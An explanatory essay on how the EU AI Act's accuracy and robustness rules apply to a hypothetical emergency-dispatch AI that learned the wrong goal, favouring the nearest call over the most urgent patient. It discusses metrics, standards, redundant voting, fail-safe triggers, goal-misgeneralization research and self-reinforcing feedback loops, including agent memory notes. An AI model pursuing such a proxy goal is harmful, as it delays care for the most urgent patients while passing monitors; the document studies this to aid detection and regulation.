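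Even a sensible metric can be misleading. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of an app that claims to detect melanoma with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that always answering "no melanoma" could score about as well across the whole population. In the dispatch provider's tests, a rule that always picked the nearer call would have scored 95%.

One remedy is balanced accuracy, which averages the scores for each type of case, giving rare types the same weight as common ones. The dispatch system's balanced accuracy is the average of 99% and 1%, which is 50%. It would have been 50% in both the provider's tests and the suburb, the same as a coin toss would score. The Spanish supervisor AESIA lists balanced accuracy among suitable metrics in its robustness guide. The provider could therefore have detected the problem with a well-known metric before selling the system, without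 suspecting that distance was the cause. It would only have needed to sort its test decisions by whether the right answer was the nearer or the farther call.

Bootstrapping, another common precaution, would not have helped. It estimates the uncertainty of a score by drawing many new test sets at random from the existing test data. If the provider had tested 2,000 decisions, it would have given a range of roughly 93% to 95% for the true accuracy. A score of 59.8% would have seemed practically impossible, because all the test data came from the city before the suburb opened.

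Providers also have to decide what score is good enough, and neither the Act nor any standard gives a figure. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues consider comparing the system with people who do the same job, but note that it isn't obvious whether to use an average person or the best one. If human dispatchers picked the more urgent call in 90% of the same tests, the dispatch system would seem safer at 94.1%. But people are more likely to go wrong when two calls are about equally urgent, while the system ignores even a cardiac arrest if it is far away. Ordinary accuracy counts these mistakes equally. The provider could give serious mistakes more weight, but it would then have to decide how many needless delays for minor injuries are as bad as one for a cardiac arrest.

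Annex IV requires providers to report accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom they intend the system to be used. For the dispatch system, a separate score for nursing home residents might reveal the wrong goal if those residents often live far from ambulance stations, but separate scores for men and women probably would not.

### The Spanish robustness guide

AESIA's guide, last revised on 10 December 2025, covers testing in more detail than Article 15 does. It describes robustness through five properties: reliability, stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability. AESIA plans to update the guide as European standards and guidelines appear.

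The dispatch system would do well on reliability, stability and sensitivity. Reliability concerns whether repeated estimates agree, and the system makes much the same choice each time it gets the same pair of calls. Stability and sensitivity both concern how much a system's output changes when its input changes. AESIA illustrates the importance of sensitivity with an insulin pump, which has to keep doses within the manufacturer's limits.

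Another of AESIA's examples applies such a test to a police system that has to distinguish true crime reports from false ones. The provider selects equal numbers of each, randomly changes 5% of the words in every report, and checks whether the system classifies the altered reports differently. If the dispatch provider altered callers' descriptions in this way, the dispatch system would pass easily, because its choice hardly depends on what callers say. A system that ranked calls by urgency would be less likely to pass, since changing a word like "breathing" could change the right answer.

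Relevance, which measures how much each input affects the output, could expose the wrong goal. A tester could take a pair of calls and swap their distances while leaving the medical descriptions alone, and the system would nearly always change its choice. If the tester instead swapped only the descriptions, so that the cardiac arrest became the sprained ankle and the reverse, the choice would hardly ever change. This test requires only the system's inputs and outputs, which matters for providers that build on another company's general-purpose model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that these providers may lack the technical information they need to demonstrate compliance.

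Someone still has to judge the result, because distance is a good reason to choose between two equally urgent patients. A test that finds some influence of distance does not by itself show a fault. AESIA acknowledges that two models can weigh their inputs differently and both be valid. It would leave the judgement to a human operator or to an automatic comparison with previously validated references.

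Testing reachability, or where an agent's series of decisions leads, could also expose the wrong goal if the tester defines success properly. The dispatch provider could simulate a whole night of emergencies and count how often a patient with a cardiac arrest waits while a crew treats a minor injury. The system would fail badly if the simulation included enough distant cardiac arrests. But it would pass if the provider defined success as every ambulance arriving at the address it was given.

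AESIA also distinguishes between local and global tests. A local test checks small changes around particular examples, such as whether a system still recognises a car in a picture rotated by 5 degrees. A global test checks whether a rule holds for every possible input. One such rule for the dispatch system would be that a cardiac arrest comes before a sprained ankle, whatever the distance. The system would break this rule almost every time the cardiac arrest was farther away. AESIA wants providers of high-risk systems to run both kinds of test, according to the state of the art. Proving a global rule mathematically is difficult for large networks, because the methods that can handle them are less precise. But one counterexample disproves a rule, and a provider could find one for the dispatch system in minutes.

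AESIA recommends assessing robustness in six steps:

1. Set the robustness objectives and choose metrics for them.
2. Plan experiments, using statistical, formal or empirical methods.
3. Carry out the experiments and record the results.
4. Analyse the results against the metrics.
5. Interpret them across all the experiments and over time.
6. Decide whether the system is robust enough, and if it isn't, return to the step that needs correcting.

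Whether a provider detects a wrong goal depends almost entirely on the first step. If the dispatch provider chooses only stability and sensitivity there, it will get good results in the next four steps and have no reason to go back at the sixth. AESIA's worked example of an employee promotion system includes relevance, along with reliability, stability and sensitivity. Its example of the police system concentrates on sensitivity, so a provider who copied it could follow the guide carefully and still miss a wrong goal.

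Other checklists have a similar weakness. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's requirements into checks an assessor could carry out. For technical robustness and safety, these include stress tests, monitoring for changes in the data, deliberately causing faults, simulated attacks, backup components and a way to hand control to a human. They don't include a check on what objective the system pursues.

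Some of these checks could still give a warning. Monitoring the data would show that the mix of emergencies had changed when the suburb opened. Buscemi and colleagues also include calibration, which checks whether a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the dispatch system reported about 94% confidence in its choices but was right 59.8% of the time, something would clearly be wrong. Neither warning would identify the goal as the cause, and both would come only after patients had waited too long.

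### Progress on European standards

The European standards on accuracy and robustness are far from ready. CEN and CENELEC accepted the Commission's first request in May 2023 but missed the deadline of 30 April 2025. Tamponi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the standards were expected by early 2026.

StandICT.eu's call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, lists accuracy and robustness as separate items in the Commission's request, but CEN and CENELEC planned to cover both in Part 2 of a series on trustworthy AI. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* notice gives the project's start date as 15 May 2025, two weeks after the original deadline. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* announced an "exceptional and temporary measure" to speed up the work on AI. A comment period on the combined part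 closed on 6 January 2026, according to ISS, the Serbian standards body.

The plan had changed by July 2026, when Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg, listed Part 2 as a standard on transparency and included no part on accuracy or robustness in its list of major standards under development. On 4 August 2026, new projects began for DIN's planned Part 4 on accuracy (prEN 18229-4) and Part 5 on robustness (prEN 18229-5). Neither German notice lists a draft or a completion date. StandICT.eu describes Part 4 only in general terms, as providing terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector.

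DIN lists a draft of Part 2 under the title "Accuracy and robustness", but the summary describes a document about transparency, so the old number is an unreliable way to find a draft.

Other standards for the Act are further along. CEN and CENELEC have published one on quality management, and in May 2026 they circulated a draft on logging for comment. Work on the accuracy and robustness parts restarted less than sixteen months before Article 15 begins to apply to emergency dispatch. The combined project had already run for more than fourteen months without producing a finished standard, so these parts could easily be late again.

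The Commission's guidelines might fill some of the gap. Nolte and colleagues note that Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Article 15. They want these to explain how providers should choose an accuracy metric, particularly one they will also use to measure robustness. In April 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no guidelines, adopted standards, benchmarks or court decisions that clarified what level of accuracy was appropriate. They were also unsure whether anyone was developing the benchmarks that Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage.

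### What the standards might contain

Tamponi and colleagues doubt that general standards can specify, for every system, which part of its performance must stay stable and which changes it must withstand.

They illustrate this with two published studies of similar AI systems for medical images. One system detected kidney cancer in tissue samples, and its developers tested it against deliberate attacks on the images. The other detected signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its developers trained it on images from a Chinese hospital and also tested it on American images. Both teams measured how well their system separated sick patients from healthy ones before and after the images changed, but a good result on one test would be little evidence that a system would do well on the other.

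To be robust, the invented dispatch system must keep choosing the most urgent patient under changes that include a weaker link between urgency and distance. A provider that defined robustness this way would almost certainly discover the wrong goal, but one that defined it as stable response times in heavy traffic would not.

To reduce this freedom, Tamponi and colleagues want general standards that set common principles and more specific standards for each field. For each field, experts would list the changes that systems are likely to meet, their causes and ways to mitigate them. The European standards organisations would also maintain a collection of recommended tests and benchmarks, to which providers could add new methods and their own experiences. As a further check, authorities would supervise tests under realistic conditions in regulatory sandboxes.

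A standard for emergency dispatch could then require a test in which distant calls are often the most urgent. Such a test would help most with proxies that are already known. A new proxy would still surprise the first provider to encounter it, and that provider might not want to tell its competitors. But many dispatch systems are probably prone to learning the same proxies, so one provider's report could help many others.

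The standards now being developed seem unlikely to be this specific. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the one on accuracy to focus on procedures and leave the choice of metrics and thresholds mostly to providers. Tamponi and colleagues describe a similar tension in official expectations. A report by the Commission's Joint Research Centre calls for a few general requirements that apply across sectors but are also clear and prescriptive enough for particular uses.

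### If a system with the wrong goal passes

Following a cited standard brings a presumption of conformity, which would matter most for the hypothetical dispatch system before it is sold. Providers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance, and if this system passed the standard's tests, its provider would have little reason to look further.

An authority could still challenge the system after the suburb opened. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues stress that standards do not replace the Act's requirements, and that providers remain fully responsible for meeting them. An accuracy of 59.8% would be good evidence against the presumption of conformity. A challenge would have been much harder before the suburb opened, when the main evidence of a problem was the pattern in a small number of mistakes.

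How much protection the provider gets also depends on how CEN and CENELEC write the standard. If the standard is a fixed list of tests, the provider could pass them and claim the presumption of conformity. If it instead requires test data that represent the conditions of use and metrics that reflect the intended purpose, the authority can argue that the provider did not follow it properly. A procedural standard of this kind could protect this provider less than a list of tests would, even though it looks less demanding.

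Separate standards for accuracy and robustness would also give separate presumptions. In the city where urgency and distance had always conflicted in 40% of decisions, the dispatch system could pass a robustness test because its score never fell, but passing would not entitle its provider to a presumption that the system was accurate. But if the accuracy standard let the provider choose average response time as its only metric, the system could meet both standards.

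## Redundancy, backup and fail-safe measures

If Article 15(4) covers a wrong goal, the provider of the hypothetical dispatch system must make it "as resilient as possible" to the wrong rankings that the goal produces. The Act suggests backup and fail-safe plans for this, but the most common versions of both would still send the ambulances to the nearest call.

### How much resilience is enough

Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level" of robustness, while paragraph 4 requires as much resilience as possible. Nolte and colleagues reconcile the two by treating paragraph 1 as a general principle that paragraph 4 makes specific, so the appropriate level of robustness is the highest one possible. What is possible depends on the system's purpose, the state of the art and Article 9, on risk management. Article 9(4) lets providers balance measures that serve different requirements, and Article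 9(5) allows some risk to remain if it is acceptable. Risk management is a continuous process under Article 9, so the provider has to reconsider the required level regularly, for example when the new suburb opens.

In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann interprets these limits using the safety engineering principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A provider must keep reducing a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. It must make a small software change that prevents a serious failure, but it doesn't have to spend a large sum to reduce a marginal risk. If the remaining risk is unacceptable even with the best available measures, the provider shouldn't supply the system.

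The Act doesn't use the phrase "reasonably practicable", and Article 15(4) doesn't mention cost, so an authority could argue for a stricter standard than Teichmann's. In the dispatch example, the choice of standard would hardly matter, because people may die as a result of the wrong rankings and some of the measures that would prevent those rankings are cheap.

### Backups and spare servers

The robustness guide by the Spanish supervisor AESIA treats redundancy mainly as a way to keep a service running. In its example of a police system that checks crime reports, the provider runs the system in several data centres so a failure in one doesn't interrupt the service. The guide also recommends backups of data, models and logs.

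These measures would protect the dispatch system against a fire in the server room, but not against a wrong goal that every copy shares. Restoring an older version of the model would help only if that version had learned a better goal and the provider knew which version it was.

### Voting among independent programs

Another kind of redundancy is N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If each of three programs fails on 1 input in 1,000, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail on the same input in only about 3 cases per million.

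In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran all 27 on the same million test cases.

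The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. To find out how often two or more would fail together if their failures were independent, Knight and Leveson used each program's failure rate, *p*. The probability that no program fails on a given test is the product of all the (1 − *p*) terms. Subtracting this and the probability of exactly one failure from 1 gives the probability that two or more fail. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the expected number of shared failures at 127 in a million tests. The actual number was 1,255, and in two of those tests eight programs failed at once.

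About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For example, more than one student had overlooked one of the two angles at which three points form a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused these shared faults. One possibility they suggested was that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to the same mistake.

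In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as programmers. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the acceptance test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many shared failures came from one geometrical mistake, which appeared in programs by different agents and in all three languages.

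Majority voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and the highest number fell from 10,469 to 419. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program in a group made, but not the ones that most of the group shared.

Buying the backup from a different company doesn't guarantee that its errors will be independent of the main system's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two language models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that this is more common among accurate models. In one dataset, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

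### Three dispatch systems with the same goal

Suppose the invented provider trains three dispatch systems separately on the same record of emergencies, and all three learn to favour the nearest call. Each picks the nearer of two calls 99% of the time, and their slips are independent. The ambulance goes wherever at least two would send it.

Each system is right in 94.1% of the provider's test decisions. If all their errors were independent, the probability of a correct majority would be:

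0.941³ + 3 × 0.941² × 0.059 ≈ 0.990

The provider might therefore expect an accuracy of 99.0%. But only the slips are independent, and the goal is the same in all three systems. The probability that the majority picks the nearer call is:

0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 ≈ 0.9997

The nearer call is the more urgent one in 95% of test decisions, so the accuracy of the vote is:

0.95 × 0.9997 + 0.05 × 0.0003 ≈ 0.950

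| | One system | Vote, if all errors were independent | Vote, with a shared goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's tests | 94.1% | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| After the suburb opens | 59.8% | 64.5% | 60.0% |

When the farther call is the more urgent, the vote is wrong 99.97% of the time, slightly worse than a single system, which is wrong 99% of the time. In the other 1% of these cases, a single system sends the ambulance to the distant patient first by chance, and the vote eliminates almost all of these correct choices.

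The provider can avoid misleading itself by testing the vote as a whole, which would show 95.0% accuracy, instead of calculating its accuracy from that of each system. Such testing is harder for systems that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

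### Disagreement as a warning

Redundant systems can use disagreement as an alarm instead of voting. Knight and Leveson describe two early examples. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. Around Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways turned the signals red when two programs gave different results.

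Such an alarm would not help if all three systems favoured the nearest call. Their slips would cause them to disagree in about 3% of decisions, both before and after the suburb opened. In the suburb, all three would agree on the wrong patient in about 39% of decisions.

It would help if one of the three systems had learned to rank by urgency instead. If that system picks the more urgent call 99% of the time, the three would disagree in about 8% of the provider's test decisions and 41% of decisions after the suburb opened, an increase that would be easy to notice. A majority vote would discard this information, because the two systems with the wrong goal would outvote the third.

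*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. A majority vote of the models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. With 15 models, some will be right by luck, so the last figure overstates what they know. Still, a reviewer who looked into the disagreements could have found many of the majority vote's errors.

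Systems trained in the same way can differ enough for redundancy to be useful. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) studied models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. It measured how often a mathematical proof could guarantee that small changes to an input would not affect a model's answer. Among models trained on images of handwritten digits, those that did well on one test set also did well on another, with a correlation of at least 96.6%. Among models trained on a dataset about frost on Mars, the correlation was as low as 31.1%. The study tested sensitivity to small changes, not goals, but it suggests that a provider can't rely on one set of test scores to identify the best of several similar models.

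The dispatch provider could train several systems from different seeds, run them on calls from the suburb and have doctors examine the calls on which the systems disagree. This costs little once the training data exist. But agreement would not prove that the systems had learned the right goal, since all of them might have learned to use distance.

In *Active Learning of Robust Models*, Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (November 2026) use a model's uncertainty, rather than disagreement between models, to identify groups of cases that are difficult for the model. The usual way to choose examples for experts to label is to pick those about which the model is least certain. They show that this fails when a model has learned a shortcut, such as recognising water birds by the water behind them, because the model is then confidently wrong about many unusual examples and experts are not asked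 to check them.

Their solution is to average the model's uncertainty over all examples from each source, such as a camera or a region, and label examples from the sources with the highest averages. This improved accuracy on the group of images that the model handled worst. The dispatch provider could treat each district as a source. If the system was less certain on average about the suburb's calls, doctors would label those first. But a system that relies on distance may be just as certain about the suburb as about the old city.

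Finding cases that reveal a wrong goal doesn't correct it by itself. Abdel Sadek and colleagues warn that the reward used for retraining may be wrong in those same unusual situations. If developers can't find any such cases before a system goes into use, they may need a different approach, such as having the system ask for help.

### What would set off a fail-safe plan

Recital 75 describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation "in the presence of certain anomalies" or outside "certain predetermined boundaries". A plan of this kind is only as good as its trigger. Here is how the dispatch system would respond to four common ones:

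| Trigger | Would the wrong goal set it off? |
|---|---|
| Low confidence | Rarely, when one call is much nearer |
| Unusual input | Probably not, since each call looks ordinary |
| Component fault | No, since every part works |
| Action outside set limits | Yes, if the limits concern which patients may wait |

Low confidence is a particularly poor trigger for a fail-safe here. A system that ranks calls by distance will probably be least certain when two calls are about equally far away and most certain when one is much farther than the other, which is when a distant patient with a cardiac arrest would wait longest.

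Confidence can be misleading in language models too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) includes a small exploratory test in which GPT-4.1 and several Claude models answered 46 difficult science questions. When models from the two companies chose the same wrong answer, both tended to be confident in it.

A trigger based on unusual inputs would do little better, because a nursing home resident with chest pain is a routine emergency. The suburb is unusual in how often the more urgent call comes from farther away, and that pattern can't be seen in any single call.

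Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested both kinds of trigger on CoinRun, the video game in which agents learn to run right instead of collecting the coin. Their agent could ask for help from a second agent trained on levels with the coin in random places. They tried five triggers based on how certain the agent was about its next action. With these, it rarely asked for help when it came across the misplaced coin. It mostly asked at the far wall, after passing the coin.

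They also tried software that detects unusual observations, either in the image of the game or in the agent's internal representation of it. This worked better than the confidence triggers. The agent collected more coins with either kind of trigger than when it never asked for help, but asking at random times worked clearly better than the confidence triggers and about as well as detecting unusual observations.

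To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the test levels themselves to decide when the agent should get help. The program given the game's image called for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The program given only the agent's internal representation called for help more often when the coin was absent. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's internal representation probably left out the coin, so no trigger that relied on it could have detected that the coin had moved.

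The invented dispatch system is different in this respect because it estimates urgency correctly before ranking the calls by distance, so a trigger could use those estimates. A real provider might not have correct estimates, and would then need a trigger that uses what the caller said, independently of the model. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a benchmark for agents that must learn when to hand over control without having practised with an expert.

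### Limits on actions

The "predetermined boundaries" in recital 75 are a better way to catch a wrong goal. The dispatch provider could set a rule that no ambulance goes to a minor injury while a patient with a suspected cardiac arrest is waiting for one. If the system issued such an order, the software would block it and alert a human dispatcher.

This works regardless of how confident the system is or what goal it has learned. The provider only needs to know which outcomes are unacceptable, and emergency doctors could list many of those in an afternoon.

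Suppose the rule always works and covers half of the suburb's decisions in which the farther call is more urgent. The share of correct decisions in the suburb would rise from 59.8% to about 80%. The remaining mistakes would mostly involve patients whose conditions differ less in urgency. The provider could add more rules, but rules that covered every pair of calls would replace the model's ranking.

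A badly chosen boundary can also make the effects of the wrong goal worse. For example, a 20-minute limit on driving time would stop ambulances from going to the most distant patients, even though it might look like a sensible safety measure.

The rule is also better if it doesn't depend on the model it checks. If the model misjudged urgency and the rule used the same estimates, they would fail together, like the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Answers to a short, fixed list of questions that a call handler asks every caller would be more independent of the model. Nolte and colleagues' view that robustness depends on all of a system's components supports this kind of redundancy, in which a simple component limits the damage a complicated one can do.

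The provider must also decide what happens after the trigger. Some systems can safely stop, as trains do at a red signal, but an ambulance service has to keep answering calls. AESIA recommends that a system alert the people responsible and shut down automatically if they don't respond within a safe time. For emergency dispatch, this would be dangerous unless something else took over immediately. The 2019 ethics guidelines, as Nolte and colleagues describe them, suggest switching to a system of fixed rules or involving a human. For dispatch, the fallback could be a dispatcher with a list of waiting calls in order of urgency, which only works if enough trained staff are on duty.

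### Clinical review and other organisational measures

Article 15(4) requires organisational measures as well as technical ones. For the dispatch system, the most useful organisational measure would probably be a regular review by doctors who had no part in developing it. This review is separate from the human oversight that Article 14 requires while a system is in use.

The doctors would need to see every call that was waiting when the system made its choice. A record showing only that an ambulance reached a patient with a sprained ankle in four minutes would look like a success, even if someone with a cardiac arrest was waiting across town. Ideally, the doctors would decide which patient should have had priority before learning what the system chose.

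They wouldn't have to review many decisions. After the suburb opens, the system chooses wrongly 40.2% of the time, so ten randomly selected decisions have a 99.4% chance of including at least one mistake (1 − 0.598¹⁰). Reviewing fifty would make it fairly clear that the mistakes nearly always favoured the nearer patient. The results of Trinh and colleagues also suggest that checking decisions at random may work better than checking only those the system is uncertain about.

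The service could also compare the system's decisions with what crews found when they arrived. If crews often reached critically ill patients late because other ambulances had gone to minor injuries, something would be wrong with the ranking, even if the system's urgency estimates looked fine. These checks come too late for the first patients, so they can't replace limits on the system's actions, but they can reveal mistakes that nobody had anticipated when writing the rules.

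AESIA recommends that committees of experts from different backgrounds look for possible harms while the provider is still designing the system. In a small company, this could be a working group. An experienced dispatcher on such a committee might well have asked what would happen to patients on the edge of the city. AESIA also wants providers to give deployers a way to report errors, and deployers to use it.

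Much of this depends on the ambulance service, which holds the patient records and employs the crews, but Article 15 binds only the provider. The provider can design the review, build the tools for it and require it in the contract. A provider that does none of these things will find it hard to argue that the system was as resilient as possible, because a few hours of a doctor's time each month would have exposed the problem.

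## Feedback loops in systems that keep learning

Suppose that, in response to a review by doctors, the provider of the hypothetical dispatch system retrains it every three months on the ambulance service's log. The new data could correct the system's tendency to prioritize the nearest call, but could also strengthen it because the system's own decisions affect which patients appear in the log.

The third subparagraph of Article 15(4) addresses this problem for high-risk systems that "continue to learn" once they are on sale or in use. The provider must remove the risk that "possibly biased outputs" influence the system's "input for future operations", or make that risk as small as possible, and must address any such feedback loops with "appropriate mitigation measures".

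### Which systems continue to learn

Nolte and colleagues read the subparagraph as covering online learning, in which a model keeps updating its parameters as new data arrive. They contrast this with offline models, which developers train once on a fixed set of data. The dispatch system falls somewhere between these if its provider retrains it every three months, because the model stays the same between updates but learns from its own use at each one.

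In its robustness guide, AESIA recommends that a system retrained in planned updates be treated the same as one that learns automatically. The Act's wording allows this because it doesn't specify how often a system must learn or whether a person has to start the process. A provider might argue that each update is a new version and that no version learns after delivery, but accepting this would let any provider escape the duty by having an employee approve each update.

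AI agents raise a harder question, because many keep notes about past tasks without changing their weights. At the end of a shift, a dispatch agent might note that callers from the new suburb often hang up and are probably not very ill. On the next shift, it would read the note and rank those callers lower. They would then wait longer and more of them would hang up, making the note look more accurate.

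This can reasonably be called learning. The Act's definition of an AI system mentions adaptiveness after deployment, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) takes adaptiveness to include accumulating memory and adjusting to feedback. *Layered Mutability* (2026), a paper on agents that modify themselves, describes an agent with lasting memory as "an evolving policy over time", even if its weights never change.

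*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) defines self-evolving agents more narrowly, including those that select what to remember but not those that only store every interaction. The dispatch agent that writes lessons for itself would qualify. One that only keeps a complete call history would not, which seems too strict for Article 15, because an agent that reads a history in which nearby patients always came first may continue the pattern.

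The rest of the subparagraph fits notes even better than it fits retraining. A note is an output that the agent later reads as input, so it literally influences "input for future operations". An agent that carries notes from one session to the next therefore probably continues to learn. The case is weaker for an agent that adapts only within a single session.

### What "possibly biased outputs" means

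Recital 67, which explains the Act's rules on data quality, describes feedback loops in much the same way as Article 15. Neither text defines "biased".

In statistics, an output is biased if it errs systematically in one direction. The dispatch system's choices are biased in this sense, since its mistakes nearly always favour the nearer patient. In everyday legal usage, bias more often means treating a group of people unfairly. Nolte and colleagues point out that research on biased outputs in feedback loops mostly concerns fairness rather than robustness. Schnitzer and colleagues label the risk behind this subparagraph "Self-Reinforcing Bias Through Feedback Loops".

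The recital supports the broader meaning because it covers biases that could affect people's health and safety and mentions discrimination separately. An authority therefore shouldn't have to show that the dispatch system disadvantages a particular group, though it probably could, since many of the patients who wait longest live in nursing homes. The word "possibly" also requires the provider to act on a risk of bias without waiting for proof.

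The duty to reduce the risk "as far as possible" is about as strict as the duty to be "as resilient as possible" to errors. For loops that the provider can't eliminate, the Act requires only "appropriate" mitigation. The possible measures depend on how the loop works.

### The predictive policing loop

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to suggest where police should go next. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues proved mathematically that such software can keep sending officers to the same place regardless of how much crime there is elsewhere (*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, 2017).

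Their simplest model has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn of red balls for A and black balls for B represents the crime records. Each day the software draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the software adds another ball of the same colour. An area with more balls gets more visits, and because the officer can find crime only where the software sends them, more visits lead to more recorded crime and more balls.

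If both areas have the same crime rate, the officer should visit them equally often. But the model settles on a random split that depends on the number of balls at the start. If it begins with one ball of each colour, every split from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The software therefore keeps sending the officer to one area more often than the other, even though their crime rates are equal.

Unequal crime rates lead to a more extreme result. Let *n*ₐ and *n*ᵦ be the numbers of balls for the two areas, and *λ*ₐ and *λ*ᵦ the chances of finding a crime on a visit. The probability that the next new ball belongs to B is:

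*n*ᵦ*λ*ᵦ / (*n*ₐ*λ*ₐ + *n*ᵦ*λ*ᵦ)

Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If the urn starts with equal numbers of balls for A and B, the next ball added has a 52.4% chance of being B's. This slight advantage grows with B's share of the balls. In the long run, the officer always goes to B, although A has almost as much crime.

Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations with estimates of drug crime in Oakland, California. Of the two areas with the most recorded incidents, the busier one should have received 56.7% of the police. When the model learned only from crimes that officers discovered, it eventually sent them there 100% of the time.

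Reports from residents weaken the loop because they don't depend on where officers are. If the model weights reported and discovered crimes equally, the paper's formula puts the busier area's share at about 60%, which is much closer to the correct figure but still too high. However, simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing program, suggested that it remained prone to runaway loops even with many reports from residents.

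The remedy is to leave some of the crimes that officers discover out of the program's input. If 90% of visits go to A, the police leave out 90% of the crimes they find there and 10% of those they find in B, which cancels out the effect of the extra visits. Ensign and colleagues filtered PredPol's input this way without changing the program. Over 300 simulated years, its predictions varied considerably but stayed around the correct ratio.

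This matters for Article 15 because it shows that a provider can reduce a loop even in a model it bought from another company and can't modify. The method has been public since 2017, so a provider would struggle to argue that the state of the art included no remedy. However, Ensign and colleagues assume that recorded crime follows true crime rates wherever officers go or residents report, and their remedy might not work without that assumption. They acknowledge that real reporting varies by area and type of crime.

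They also observe that PredPol predicts where incidents will enter the records, rather than where crime will happen. Predicting records is a reasonable substitute for predicting crime as long as the records are representative. Once the program's predictions determine what the police record, it can become very good at predicting the records while getting worse at predicting crime, which is what people bought it to do.

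### Retraining the dispatch system on its own log

Something similar can happen to the hypothetical dispatch system. In the new suburb, the nearer call is also the more urgent one in 60 out of 100 decisions. In the other 40, ignoring its rare slips, the system passes over the more urgent caller.

Suppose half of those 40 callers give up and get a relative to drive them to hospital. No crew examines them, so doctors can't judge afterwards how urgent their calls were, and the provider leaves these 20 decisions out of the log. The nearer call was the more urgent in 60 of the 80 decisions that remain in the log, which is 75%, up from 60%.

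More generally, let *a* be the true agreement and *g* the share of passed-over callers who give up. Then:

recorded agreement = *a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *g*))

If 90% of them gave up, the logged agreement rate would be about 94%, almost the same as the 95% in the provider's original tests. The provider could then look at a year of data from the suburb and see nothing unusual.

Even if only half of them give up, the system's accuracy as measured from the log rises from about 60% to about 75%, although no patient has received better care.

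Retraining on this log rewards the preference for the nearest call more than retraining on a complete log would. Even so, the first round of retraining might improve the system. Distance and urgency conflicted in only 5% of decisions in the original record, and they still conflict in 25% of decisions in the thinned-out log. In the maze experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, conflicts in about 10% of levels were enough for ordinary training to produce the right goal.

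The danger increases if the preference survives retraining and people lose confidence in the service. Suppose that, every three months, half of the remaining distant patients with the more urgent calls stop calling for an ambulance:

| Rounds of patients giving up | Decisions left in the log, out of the original 100 | Recorded agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60% |
| 1 | 80 | 75% |
| 2 | 70 | 86% |
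| 3 | 65 | 92% |
| 4 | 62.5 | 96% |

After a year, distance predicts urgency better in the log than it did in the provider's tests. Even a new system trained from scratch on this log could easily learn to prefer the nearest call, in which case the feedback loop would have given it a wrong goal that it didn't start with.

The provider could make things worse if it saved money on doctors by treating the system's own choices as the correct answers. The nearer call would then count as the more urgent one in 99% of decisions, and retraining would reinforce the choices the system already makes.

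The provider can correct the log by giving more weight to the kinds of cases that are likely to go missing. If half of the passed-over callers give up, the provider can count each of the 20 remaining decisions of that kind twice. This gives 60 decisions on one side and 40 on the other, which restores the true agreement of 60%. The remedy of Ensign and colleagues uses the same statistical principle. The correction works here only if the provider knows how many callers gave up and if those callers resemble the ones who stayed on the line. The ambulance service would therefore have to record abandoned calls, and preferably ring some of those callers back.

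AESIA's advice on learning systems would help less. It focuses on declining performance, for example when the data change or a model forgets what it learned earlier. One of its suggestions for preventing forgetting is to replay old examples during training. This could backfire for the dispatch system, because it learned its preference for the nearest call from those examples.

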